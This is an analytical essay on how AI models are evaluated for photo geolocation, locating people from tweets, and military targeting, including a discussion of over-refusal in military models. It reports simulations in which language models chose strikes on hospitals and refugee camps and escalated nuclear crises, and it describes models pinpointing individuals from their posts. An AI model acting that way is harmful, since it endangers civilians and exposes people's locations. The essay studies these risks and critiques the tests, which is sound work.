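Anthropic concludes that the best models are "approaching superhuman capabilities for geolocating outdoor photos". It took its human scores from Haas and colleagues and had no people attempt its own photos. Haas and colleagues had recorded 458 matches of GeoGuessr, an online game in which players see a Google Street View scene and mark where they think it is on a map. The median error was 151 km in the game's top division (the best 0.01% of players), 174 km in the next division Anthropic lists, and 1,714 km in a much weaker one. On these figures, both Mythos models beat the best players, and Opus 5 is about level with the second group.

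The players and the models were given different pictures, and some of the differences favoured the players while others favoured the models. Players could look around and move through the scene, while the models got a single still image. But the game gets harder with every round. PIGEON, a specialised model built by Haas and colleagues, had a median error of 44 km on ordinary Street View locations and a larger one in the live matches, so the players' scores probably understate their ability. Anthropic had also removed the photos that nobody could locate.

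The kind of picture matters most for street-level accuracy. Haas and colleagues built another model, PIGEOTTO, whose median error was similar on a set of Flickr photos (383 km) and a set of Street View images (415 km). But it got within a kilometre on 10.4% of the Flickr photos and only 0.7% of the Street View images. They had trained it mostly on Flickr photos, which explains part of the gap. Anthropic compares medians, where this problem seems smaller. Still, nobody can say whether the Mythos models are ahead of the players, or by how much, until both are tested on the same photos.

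PIGEON had already outperformed GeoGuessr's top division of players in 2023, and it won all six of its games against one of the world's best professionals. General-purpose models can now do this without special training.

The more serious problem, I would argue on behalf of any working analyst, is that the game rewards the wrong thing. 

Haas and colleagues worked out the scoring formula as approximately 5000 × e^(−d/1492.7), where d is the error in kilometres. A guess 500 metres away earns about 4,998 points and one 5 km away earns about 4,983, so players have little reason to find the exact spot. Anthropic didn't compare its models with professional investigators, who need a photo's exact location and can spend hours looking for it with maps and satellite images.

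### What outsiders found with other photos

Nobody seems to have rerun Anthropic's tests on the same material. The closest thing to a replication is *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, from Bellingcat, a group that investigates wars and crimes using public material. Postma and Ramalho (2026) tested the "superhuman" claim with 52 photos that had never appeared online, many of them deliberately hard. Each model had to give a single set of coordinates.

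Several models located at least 10 of the 52 photos to within a kilometre, and the best located more than half to within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Ten out of 52 is 19%, close to Anthropic's own figures, but with so few photos the true rate could be from about 11% to 32%.

Postma and Ramalho accept that models have improved markedly and can narrow down a location faster than a person under some conditions. But they criticise the models' accuracy over the last few kilometres, because no model came close to finding the exact spot every time. They point out that in military use a wrong location can lead to deaths. To measure this accuracy, they added a logarithmic score that gives as much credit for cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres as from 500 km to 50 km. This score suits targeting much better than the GeoGuessr formula.

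Older models also do well on some sets of photos. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) includes results for a small part of DoxBench, a privacy benchmark. GPT-5 got within a kilometre on 20% of the photos and Claude Opus 4.5 on 23%, about the same share as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test. Their median errors were about 5 km and 3 km, against 37 km for Mythos Preview. Since Opus 4.5 is an older model than Opus 5, the DoxBench photos were probably easier to place, so median errors from different sets of photos can't be compared directly.

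*Hiding in Plain Sight* is mainly about a defence that makes small changes to a photo so that models misjudge where it was taken. The changes cut the share of guesses within a kilometre to between 0% and 3% and raised the median errors to between 32 and 79 km. Errors of that size would hide someone's street but often not their region.

Progress has been fast but uneven. *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models* (Jay, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reported median errors just under 300 km for many general-purpose models on Street View images. Giving models extra tools cut the error by up to 30.6%, so Anthropic's test without tools may understate what a determined user could achieve. GPT-5 did worse than some of its predecessors in Bellingcat's results from August 2025, carried by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. Two versions of GPT-5 placed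 a Dutch beach, at Noordwijk, in France, and only Google's AI Mode located it correctly.

Researchers at Georgia Tech also found that language models are almost as good as the world's best players but struggle to explain their reasoning. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a February 2026 report from the campaign group Privacy International, working with three universities, warns that it is hard to know how closed models arrive at a location. A colleague can check Casapu's signposts, but if a model gives the right answer for the wrong reasons, checking those reasons doesn't help an analyst decide whether to trust the answer.

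### Tweets

For its text test, Anthropic used GeoText, a public collection of tweets from 2010, each tagged with a location. Anthropic hid the locations and asked models to find each user's home from one week of posts. "Home" meant the centre of the small area from which the user had sent the most messages, so for some people it could be an office or a college. After Anthropic dropped users with no clear home, 1,697 remained. The models could use a restricted search tool.

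The median errors ranged from 20.1 km for Mythos Preview to 31.3 km for Sonnet 5, with GLM 5.2 at 31.0 km. The task was narrower than the photo test, where the errors were larger. Half the users lived within 727 km of New York City, so always guessing New York would have given a median error of 727 km, whereas the photos came from all over the world.

An estimate that is off by 20 km usually identifies the right metropolitan area, but not the neighbourhood or address. Anthropic reports that at least one of six models placed 135 users, or 8%, within a kilometre of their actual location. The best single model must have found at least 23 of them, since six models that each found 22 would reach only 132, so its success rate was between 1.4% and 8%. Someone searching for a real person could also run six models, but wouldn't know which of the six answers was right.

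The 135 users gave themselves away to very different degrees:

- 95 (70%) had mentioned something explicit, such as a college dormitory, a named venue, a street or a zip code.
- 17 (13%) had left only indirect clues, such as dialect, slang, local radio, transit lines or sports teams.
- 23 (17%) were mostly lucky guesses, where a model chose the middle of a city and the user happened to live nearby.

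Without the lucky guesses, the total is 112 users, or 6.6%. The 17 with only indirect clues are 1% of all users tested. They are the most worrying group, because regional ways of speaking are much harder to hide than a street name. So far, though, most of the users located precisely had more or less said where they were.

Anthropic also checked whether models had memorised the dataset. It gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where the users lived. The median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, no better than always guessing New York. This is good evidence that the models hadn't memorised the dataset's list of users and locations, but they may have seen some of the tweets elsewhere under the writers' real usernames. Anthropic also blocked searches that contained a pseudonym or copied part of a user's post, and found no attempts to retrieve the dataset.

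These limits on searching may have lowered the scores. Anthropic suspects that models with unrestricted web access and several rounds of research would do better, and might differ more from one another, but it has been cautious about testing this. But more research doesn't always help. In one case, a user had posted a memorial to their grandmother that included her surname. Both Mythos models searched family records and found the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

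The age of the tweets makes the results harder to apply today. Everyone in GeoText had also attached locations to their messages, so they were probably less careful about privacy than someone with a reason to hide. Lermen and colleagues had the same problem with people who had linked their own accounts. Researchers can only check a model's answers when they already know who someone is or where they live, and these people tend to be easier to identify or locate.

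### Models that anyone can download

No company can cut off a user who runs Kimi K3 or GLM 5.2 privately, which makes these models more important than their scores alone would indicate. Anthropic reports that the open-weight models it tested typically performed between Sonnet 5 and the Mythos models. When locating people from their tweets, Kimi K3 was 6 km less accurate than the best model, even though it used the search tool for only 57% of users, while the Claude models used it for over 99%. Its clearest weakness was linking accounts that belonged to careful people.

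Much smaller open-weight models can locate holiday photos. According to Clubic's *90% du temps, une photo de vacances suffit à trahir votre position*, the security company McAfee tested two of them on its own computers, using 21,236 travel photos from public collections and 102 unpublished ones from volunteers. Qwen3 VL 30B got the city and country right 91% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B did so 87% of the time.

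Naming a city is easier than giving coordinates, and travel photos tend to show famous places, so these rates are not directly comparable with the far lower ones in Anthropic's test. Most of the photos were public, so the models could have seen them in training. McAfee sells protection against the scams it says such photos make possible. Still, the test shows that recognising a tourist destination no longer requires a leading model or a company's permission.

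The weaker models are also closer to the ones people have misused. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the cases involved Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than Fable or Mythos models. Someone who could do that work with Sonnet 5 could probably do much of it with Kimi K3, which matched or beat Sonnet 5 in all three tests, except that its median error on photos was 1 km larger.

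## What a fuller evaluation would have to measure

The tests so far show roughly how often models match the right accounts or come close to the right place. Before acting on a model's answer, a user would also need to know whether it identifies the right person, how serious the model's errors are, how old its information is, and whether it indicates when it lacks enough information to answer. How good the answer has to be depends on how the user plans to use it.

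### Target location error

Armed forces call the distance between where a target is and where they think it is the *target location error*. The weapon has an error of its own. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) measures this by the radius of a circle around the target within which half the weapons should fall, and treats the total error as a statistical combination of the two. If they are independent and both scatter evenly around the true point, the formula is:

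total error = √(location error² + weapon error²)

A weapon error of 5 metres and a location error of 5 metres give a total error of about 7 metres. If the location error rises to 50 metres, the total is 50.2 metres, and a more accurate weapon would hardly reduce it. This is why *Integrated Fire Support* (2004), an American study, called for sensors whose location error was comparable to the weapon's.

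The best model's median error on tweets was about 20 km. A circle with that radius covers 1,257 square kilometres, about four-fifths of Greater London, and half the targets would be outside it. If a warhead destroyed everything within 30 metres, covering the circle would take more than 440,000 of them.

The same estimate could be quite useful for surveillance planning. A security service can use it to decide which regional office should take the case and which local records to search first, then narrow down the location with phone data or informants.

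The strictest standard in the photo tests is a guess within 1 km, but much smaller errors are still dangerous in a battle. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014), 90% of urban engagements happen with the two sides within 50 metres of each other, and the risk of hitting friendly troops grows once the location error is larger than their distance from the target.

### How wrong the wrong answers are

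An evaluation should report the share of a language model's answers that fall within several distances, such as 50 metres, 1 km and 25 km, and how far off the worst tenth are. A single figure describes the errors of many sensors fairly well, but not those of language models. If a sensor's errors scatter in the usual bell-shaped way and half fall within 10 metres, 90% should fall within about 18 metres. Mythos Preview's median error on photos was 37 km. If its errors had scattered in the same way, about one guess in 2,000 would have been within a kilometre, but nearly one in four was.

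The Air Force guide also distinguishes accuracy, meaning closeness to the truth, from precision, which here means how closely repeated measurements agree. A model that outputs the same wrong village five times is precise but inaccurate. A model can also give coordinates to six decimal places, which implies an error of about ten centimetres, when even the town is only a guess.

A fuller evaluation would have to score location and identity together, which Anthropic's tests didn't do. Suppose a model identifies the right person 80% of the time and finds a person's street 25% of the time. If these successes are independent, it gets both right in 20% of cases. In another 5%, it gives the correct street for the wrong person. That may be the worst result, because it is precise enough for someone to act on.

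### When no answer is better

Suppose two models try to locate 100 people. Model A gives a location for everyone and is right 60 times. Model B gives a location for only 50 people, is right 48 times, and returns "unknown" for the other 50. A has more correct answers, but it also has 40 wrong ones, compared with two for B.

To compare them, we can score a correct answer as 1, "unknown" as 0, and a wrong answer as −*c*. A then scores 60 − 40*c* and B scores 48 − 2*c*. The values of *c* below are invented.

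| Use of the answer | Cost of a wrong answer (*c*) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which records to search first | 0.05 | 58 | 47.9 |
| Putting a household under surveillance | 1 | 20 | 46 |
| Approving a strike | 10 | −340 | 28 |

B is better as soon as a wrong answer does about a third as much harm as a right answer does good. But answering "unknown" can also do harm, because a launcher that nobody locates may fire again, and a real evaluation would need to count that too. It would also have to consider who is harmed. Civilians suffer most of the harm from a mistaken strike, so if staff choose *c* by how much a mistake harms them, they will set it too low.

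The same reasoning gives a threshold for acting. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, acting on it has an expected value of *p* − (1 − *p*)*c*, where *c* is the harm from acting on a wrong answer relative to the benefit of acting on a right one. That value is positive only when *p* is greater than *c* ÷ (1 + *c*). If *c* is 10, acting requires at least 91% confidence; if *c* is 0.05, 5% is enough. These thresholds work only if the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Testers need many high-confidence cases to check this, because commanders would make strike decisions in that range. A test that requires coordinates every time, as Bellingcat's did, can't show whether a model would decline to answer when it should.

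### Old, false and conflicting reports

A model may also be confident because nobody told it that a record was out of date. Ben Van Roo, who runs a defence AI company, wrote *Measuring the Machines that Kill* after a strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, that probably resulted from old targeting data. He describes a "fluency trap", in which a language model can turn records into a confident paragraph that leaves out warning signs, such as an empty field or a date of 2013, that are easy to see in a database. Van Roo doesn't claim that this happened at Minab, but he points out that it is easy to test for.

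He proposes six benchmarks:

- whether a model points out stale records or writes over the gap
- how well it combines reports, some of them degraded, contradictory or stale, compared with analysts and older language software
- how often it misses protected sites, compared with human reviewers under time pressure
- how good targeting is with and without the model when the time available is fixed
- whether its errors follow a pattern that reviewers would stop noticing
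- how often it presents a guess as a fact when the data are incomplete

Evaluators could make the first measurement stricter by changing only a report's date. A model should lose nearly all confidence in where a truck is if the sighting is a year old, but very little in where a bridge is. American army staffs already limit how old and how inaccurate a target's location can be for an attack, so a model's answer should include the date of the oldest fact it depends on.

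A fuller evaluation would also measure how much a false report lowers a model's accuracy, by testing the model on the same case with and without the report. A test that uses only genuine reports will overstate how well a model does against an enemy who plants evidence. Some cases should have no answer that the evidence supports, to identify models that always give one.

Van Roo complained that AI companies had published nothing about how their models perform in targeting work. Anthropic's September tests partly fill that gap, but they don't cover stale records or protected sites. Van Roo guesses that a language model makes each targeting decision perhaps 5–8% more accurate. He calls his figures illustrative, and his company sells software for managing such models.

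### People and models together

Time is a poor measure of AI in targeting on its own, though retired targeting officer Jesse Crifasi lists it as the most compelling one in his Modern War Institute article. According to Van Roo, a senior targeting officer can process 80 targets an hour with the Maven platform and 30 without it. But Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) reports that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time as of 2024, against 84% for human analysts, in evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

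Suppose, for illustration, that these accuracy figures applied to the officer's decisions. The officer would get about 25 targets right and 5 wrong in an hour without Maven, and 48 right and 32 wrong with it. Correct decisions would nearly double, but mistakes would rise more than sixfold. In practice, an officer would catch some of Maven's errors, but the two accuracy figures aren't enough to calculate how many.

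Testers therefore have to measure the person and the model together. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook on testing during development, calls for tests of human-machine teaming and "calibrated trust", which means relying on a system about as much as its reliability justifies. Experiments on automation bias suggest that people often rely on automated systems too much.

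A good experiment would randomly assign analysts to work with or without the model on the same cases, with the same time limit, and would also test the model alone. If analysts got 70% of cases right without the model and 78% with it, the uplift would be 8 percentage points. If the model alone got 80% right, the analysts would be making its answers slightly worse. The control group should have search engines and older software, because a hostile user would have them too.

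Anthropic used a control group in Project Fetch, an earlier experiment with a robot dog. It randomly assigned eight employees with little robotics experience to a team with Claude or a team without it. Because the members of each team worked together, the experiment compared only two teams, and one good organiser could have caused the difference in their results. A targeting study would need many analysts or teams, and would need to measure novices and experts separately, since a model may help a beginner a lot and a specialist hardly at all.

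### Danger and reliability

An AI company tests a model's targeting ability to find out whether a hostile user could do harm with it, while an army wants to know whether it can depend on the model. If the model can locate only 5% of people, the company can worry a little less, but the army should not rely on it.

The two kinds of test also need different conditions. To test for danger, evaluators should give the model good tools, skilled users and several attempts, because a determined attacker would have them. Otherwise, a low score may only show that the evaluators didn't try hard enough. To test for reliability, they should use ordinary staff and messy data, and look at both average and worst results. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That may be enough for an attacker who can see which attempt worked, but it is too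 unreliable for a unit that needs the first attempt to succeed.

A model that scores poorly can still be dangerous. The classifier in the earlier city example was right about only 27% of the people it flagged, which should rule it out for choosing whom to attack. But a regime that doesn't mind wrongly arresting three people to catch one could still use it.

Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, a set of tests with the company Andon Labs, shows how much the choice between best and average results can matter. The task was to program a small drone to find a person in an office from a photo and follow them. Andon Labs divided it into five parts: building a map from video, locating the drone on it, flying between rooms, detecting the person and following them. It tested 15 models in simulation, and its own staff, working with coding agents, set the standard to beat. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met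 that standard on four parts when judged by its best of ten runs, but on only three when judged by its average. With a real drone, it followed the person more closely than the reference software did, but it couldn't fly from room to room by itself and once mistook a wall for a doorway. The drone flew slowly in one office with few people, so success there wouldn't show that a model could do the same in a crowd outdoors.

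Fable 5 failed at moving between rooms because mistakes in its map carried over into later steps, and the same can happen in a kill chain. Van Roo guesses that, before language models, targeting systems were 80–85% accurate at identifying objects, 85–90% at locating them and 65–75% at filtering out unlawful targets. If the errors are independent, multiplying the middle values gives about a 51% chance of getting all three steps right. The same arithmetic applies to real figures, so evaluators who score each step separately can miss how bad the final result is.

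### Who could do this testing

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether weapons work before troops receive them. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 had been filled. By January 2026 the number of positions had risen to 45, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from GAO, the audit agency of the U.S. Congress.

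The office's list of programs to oversee fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The staff cuts don't account for all of this, because some programs had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. But staff told GAO they now had more programs than before, programs outside their expertise, or both. Defense News notes that GAO found a risk of hidden faults but did not confirm a case of one. The figures cover weapons of every kind, so they show a general shortage of testers but give little information about AI in particular.

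Hegseth argued that the office had redundant functions and that the changes would save $300 million a year. He later defended faster purchasing in general, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That could be a reasonable trade for a truck, since the driver will notice when it breaks down, but it is a worse one for software that identifies buildings, because its mistakes may go unnoticed until someone investigates what a bomb hit.

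Kane and Chaudhry made the most detailed criticism of AI testing after the Iran campaign, in which American forces used Claude through Maven. The Pentagon wants to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that none of its offices can test them properly in that time. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Office began building clearer test procedures this spring, then lost staff to buyouts and a return-to-office order. Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance subcommittee for AI, and the Pentagon missed all three deadlines. Meanwhile, it relies on benchmarks from the companies that sell the models.

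Kane and Chaudhry also claim that nobody "inside or outside the program" can say how many of Maven's identifications in the campaign were correct. They can hardly know this about people inside the program, who may have classified records. But the most recent public figure is the 60% from 2024, which is too old to describe the current system. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, but others with different interests agree about the shortage of testing. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, said the Pentagon was "not well postured yet" to test AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

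Slow testing also has drawbacks. Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the old barriers needed to go, and a security authorisation that takes 12 to 18 months makes little sense for a model that changes every few weeks. Human analysts who are right 84% of the time also keep making mistakes while they wait for better tools. Kane and Chaudhry propose speeding up the security checks but keeping a separate test of whether the model does what its seller claims. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler likewise wants the Pentagon to modernise testing instead of eliminating it, partly because gutting it could discourage adoption.

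Kane and Chaudhry want Congress to fund independent testing at universities and research centres. Evaluators would compare each new version of a model with human analysts on classified data, test whether hidden instructions can manipulate its output, and measure how carefully operators check that output at wartime speed. This seems right, but it would take a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a model mistakes fewer than one in a hundred protected buildings for military ones, testers would need it to classify about 300 verified cases without an error. They would have to repeat this for every version, using new cases if the old ones had been in the model's training data.

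*AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, a set of proposed rules for testing military AI, recommends using data from conditions as close as possible to real operations. It allows synthetic data as a supplement, since armed forces have few chances to collect data on enemy targets and enemies try to stop them. Synthetic data would have the same weakness as Anthropic's machine-written posts.

### Whether to publish the tests

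A published ranking of models on a targeting test shows a hostile user which one to download, and a detailed account of their failures shows an enemy what kind of camouflage works. A public benchmark also gives developers a score to improve. In the thread *Should we be worried about how good AI is getting at coding*, which discussed Drone-Bench, the benchmark that came out of Project Pilot, one participant worried that a published test could start a race nobody had been thinking about, because whichever country was behind would try to close the gap. Another replied that such tests are certainly dual use but that it is "better to know than to stick your head in the sand".

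Secrecy also has drawbacks. Bellingcat could challenge Anthropic's claim about "superhuman" geolocation only because Anthropic had published it. If nobody publishes results, legislators have to rely on what sellers and armed forces tell them, and people these systems might misidentify can't find out how often that happens.

Testers can publish results while keeping the test itself private. Andon Labs published its results and a general description of the tasks, but ran the evaluations itself and didn't give Anthropic access to Drone-Bench, which also makes it harder for Anthropic to train a model on the test. Outsiders can't check the scoring, but a second laboratory could if it were given private access to the test. For military systems, an independent centre could keep the images and the exact weaknesses classified and still publish error rates for broad categories, such as how often a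 system mistakes a civilian building for a military one. The public needs that rate most, and an enemy would learn little from it.

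## Experiments on what models choose to strike and whether people check them

A model that identifies every building correctly might still recommend bombing a hospital. Tests of location and identification can't detect this because they don't cover the choice of what to attack. Researchers study that choice with simulated wars and written legal problems. Other experiments test whether people notice when a machine's advice is wrong.

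### A simulated air war

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted a set-up that Rivera and colleagues had used to study whether language models escalate crises. Each simulation had six invented countries, all run by the same model, and lasted 14 turns. On every turn, the model playing each country wrote out its reasoning and picked three actions from a list of 30. A "world model" then summarised what had happened, and the countries responded on the next turn.

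Half of the actions were strikes. Five were on military targets such as airbases, five on purely civilian ones such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The law of war has no dual-use category. A power station is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage; otherwise it is a civilian object. Even if it is a military objective, the attacker must weigh the harm to civilians who depend on it.

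Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, whose makers had contracts with the U.S. Department of Defense. Each model played 30 simulations: ten in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, with everything else in the scenario unchanged. Four metrics summarise the results:

- *Civilian Target Rate* (CTR) is the average number of strikes on purely civilian targets per simulation. Despite its name, it is a count and not a percentage.
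- *Dual-use Target Rate* (DTR) is the average number of strikes on dual-use targets per simulation.
- *Mean SNCV* is the average number of civilian deaths to expect from each strike on a civilian or dual-use target.
- *Max SNCV* takes the deadliest such strike in each simulation and averages these across simulations.

SNCV, or "simulated non-combatant casualty value", is modelled on an American practice in which staff estimate civilian deaths before a strike and refer the strike to a higher authority if the estimate passes a threshold, reportedly 30 deaths during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Each kind of target has a fixed value, averaged from three real attacks in a conflict database. A bridge counts as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30, a refugee camp as 86 and a hospital as 210.

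| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | CTR (95% interval) | DTR | Mean SNCV, turns 1–4 | Mean SNCV, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

LLaMA-3.1 was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini-2.5 to strike a civilian target at least once. The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5, and the three models hardly differed on dual-use strikes. LLaMA-3.1 also had the highest Mean and Max SNCV, though only its difference from GPT-4o was significant. All three models picked deadlier targets as the war went on.

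Civilian strikes were clustered, which the averages don't show. Gemini-2.5 made 27 in 30 simulations, but all of them occurred in just five simulations, an average of more than five each. LLaMA-3.1 made about 104 in 20 simulations, also about five each. The models therefore seem to differ mainly in how often they start attacking civilians, and much less in how many strikes follow. Retaliation may explain this, since six copies of one model were reacting to each other's attacks. The clustering also means that Gemini-2.5's good score is based on only five simulations with civilian strikes out of 30, and the true share of its simulations with such strikes could be anywhere from about 6% to 35%.

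Drinkall found little regional bias. Civilian strikes didn't differ significantly by region for any model, but Gemini-2.5 made 82% more dual-use strikes in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 made 48% more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. These differences needn't reflect prejudice. They could come from a reasonable assumption that a war in the South China Sea would happen mostly on water, where there are fewer bridges and railway stations to bomb.

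### What invented stakes can show

If every country used all three of its actions, each simulation contained 252 choices. Picking at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes, compared with 3.5 for the worst model, so the models did avoid civilian targets most of the time. But the list labelled refugee camps as such, and the models should not have struck any of them.

A simulation like this can refute the claim that a model will never choose a civilian target, since one case is enough, but it can't prove it. A model with no civilian strikes in 30 simulations could still make one in up to about 10% of runs. Comparing models is also reasonable, because they all faced the same list and scenario.

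The rates shouldn't be applied to real wars. Drinkall accepts that a list in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that nobody tested how much the results depend on the wording of the prompts. No people played the game for comparison. People who would never bomb a city often do so in strategy games, and a model's training text presumably includes plenty of war fiction. All three models are now old, and the results don't show how a version that an army has trained for its own use would behave.

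Mean SNCV also doesn't reflect how many strikes a model makes. A model that bombed a hundred bridges would score 5, while one that bombed a single railway station would score 30. Neither SNCV metric includes what the attacker gains from a strike, so neither can measure proportionality.

More importantly for targeting, the simulation gave the models the true identity of every target. A model that never picks an option marked "school" would still recommend striking a school that its records list as a barracks. Good scores in the simulation therefore don't replace the tests of stale and false reports in the previous section.

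Armies that use simulations to choose a model also risk picking the wrong one, because ranking models by how often they win can penalize restraint. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 play opponents in nuclear crises. It reports that GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended scenarios became "a self-reinforcing losing pattern", because its opponents could escalate without fear of a response. Claude was better at threatening to go one step further, and in one match against another copy of itself it chose an expanded nuclear campaign.

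### Knowing the law and applying it

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 136 scenarios from real wars since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. Each model had to recommend a course of action. Three language models then checked the answers against checklists that experts in military law had drawn up from the legal principles.

Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92.0% of the situations where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three large open-weight models scored between 75.6% and 82.2%. Three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31.0% and 38.5%, and some of their answers authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

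The small models matter because a unit at the front may lack a reliable connection to a data centre. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to save memory, storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, its compliance worsened from 31.0% to 7.5%.

Disproportionate force made up 38% of all violations, strikes on protected sites 27%, and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failing to notice a legal constraint, because models that mentioned the relevant constraints more often also complied more often. That explanation is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because the larger models did better at nearly everything.

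The exact scores may be unreliable. The three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were also contestants, and two of them took the top two places. The paper also dates the tests to January and February 2026, which seems to be before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro. Biased judging could explain the gap between 92% and 85%, but probably not the gap between 92% and 31%.

Models do well when researchers simply ask about the rules. GPT-4o has an accuracy of 95.4% on *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a benchmark of over 500 questions on military law and rules of engagement. In an experiment in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), eight models received 322 prompts that openly asked for violations, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the prompts, and GPT-4o refused more than 98%.

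Yet GPT-4o struck civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations. These results conflict less than they seem to. An average of 1.5 civilian strikes among 252 choices is an error rate of 0.6%, which would look excellent in a test of single questions but would still mean civilian deaths over a long war with many decisions. The model was also never given an illegal order to refuse in the simulations.

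### Refusing military questions

Refusal rates depend heavily on what researchers ask. In *ARMOR 2025*, the highest refusal rate for any model was 1.7%. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public and three military models on questions written by veterans of the US Army and special forces, and found refusal rates as high as 98.2%. The paper presents many of these refusals as failures, because soldiers have legitimate reasons to ask about violence, terrorism and weapons.

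A model that refuses more often doesn't necessarily apply the law better. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1%, but Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law more often. The leading commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union. Li and colleagues consider the violence and legal dilemmas in the two groups equivalent, so the refusals look more like a filter for controversial subjects than a judgement about harm.

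Refusals can also do harm by keeping a model from explaining why a soldier shouldn't shoot. *ARMOR 2025* notes that refusals tend to concentrate on high-stakes questions, such as when troops may open fire or how they must treat detainees.

### Whether people follow wrong advice

Armed forces usually answer worries about a model's choices by pointing out that a person approves them. That person may accept the model's output without adequate checking, which is called *automation bias*, or reject its advice even though it is more reliable than they are, which is called *algorithm aversion*.

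Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds with parts of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

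People changed their answer after 23% of recommendations, and did so more often when the source was well tested. They followed a well-tested human analyst most often, but when the source was still being tested, they followed the AI more often than the human.

The probability of switching after AI advice also varied with people's background in AI. It was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among beginners, who learn enough about AI to trust it before they learn how it fails. People who did worse in practice also switched more often, from 18% of the time for those with a perfect score to over 25% for those with no correct answers.

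Participants got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so most of them had good reason to want help, and switching was not necessarily a mistake. The experiment shows much more about what makes people defer to advice than about how often they defer wrongly.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the earlier survey's task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from that survey who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all trials in these rounds, including ones where the AI was right. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice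 and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

Cadets also paid more attention to the quality of the source. They switched 8.5% of the time for well-tested sources and 4.6% for those still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. This is encouraging, and training may well be the reason, but the study can't establish that because the army selects its cadets, these cadets volunteered for the survey, and they took it three years after the public did.

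The paper's other main finding, that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias, seems doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but they count advice as followed only if the person changed their answer. A cadet who was already right, and whose answer matched the AI's, would therefore count as having rejected good advice. The analysis seems to include nearly all of these cases, since it covers 516 trials and there should be about 524 with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, AI advice in four of nine conditions). The true rate of rejection is probably much lower.

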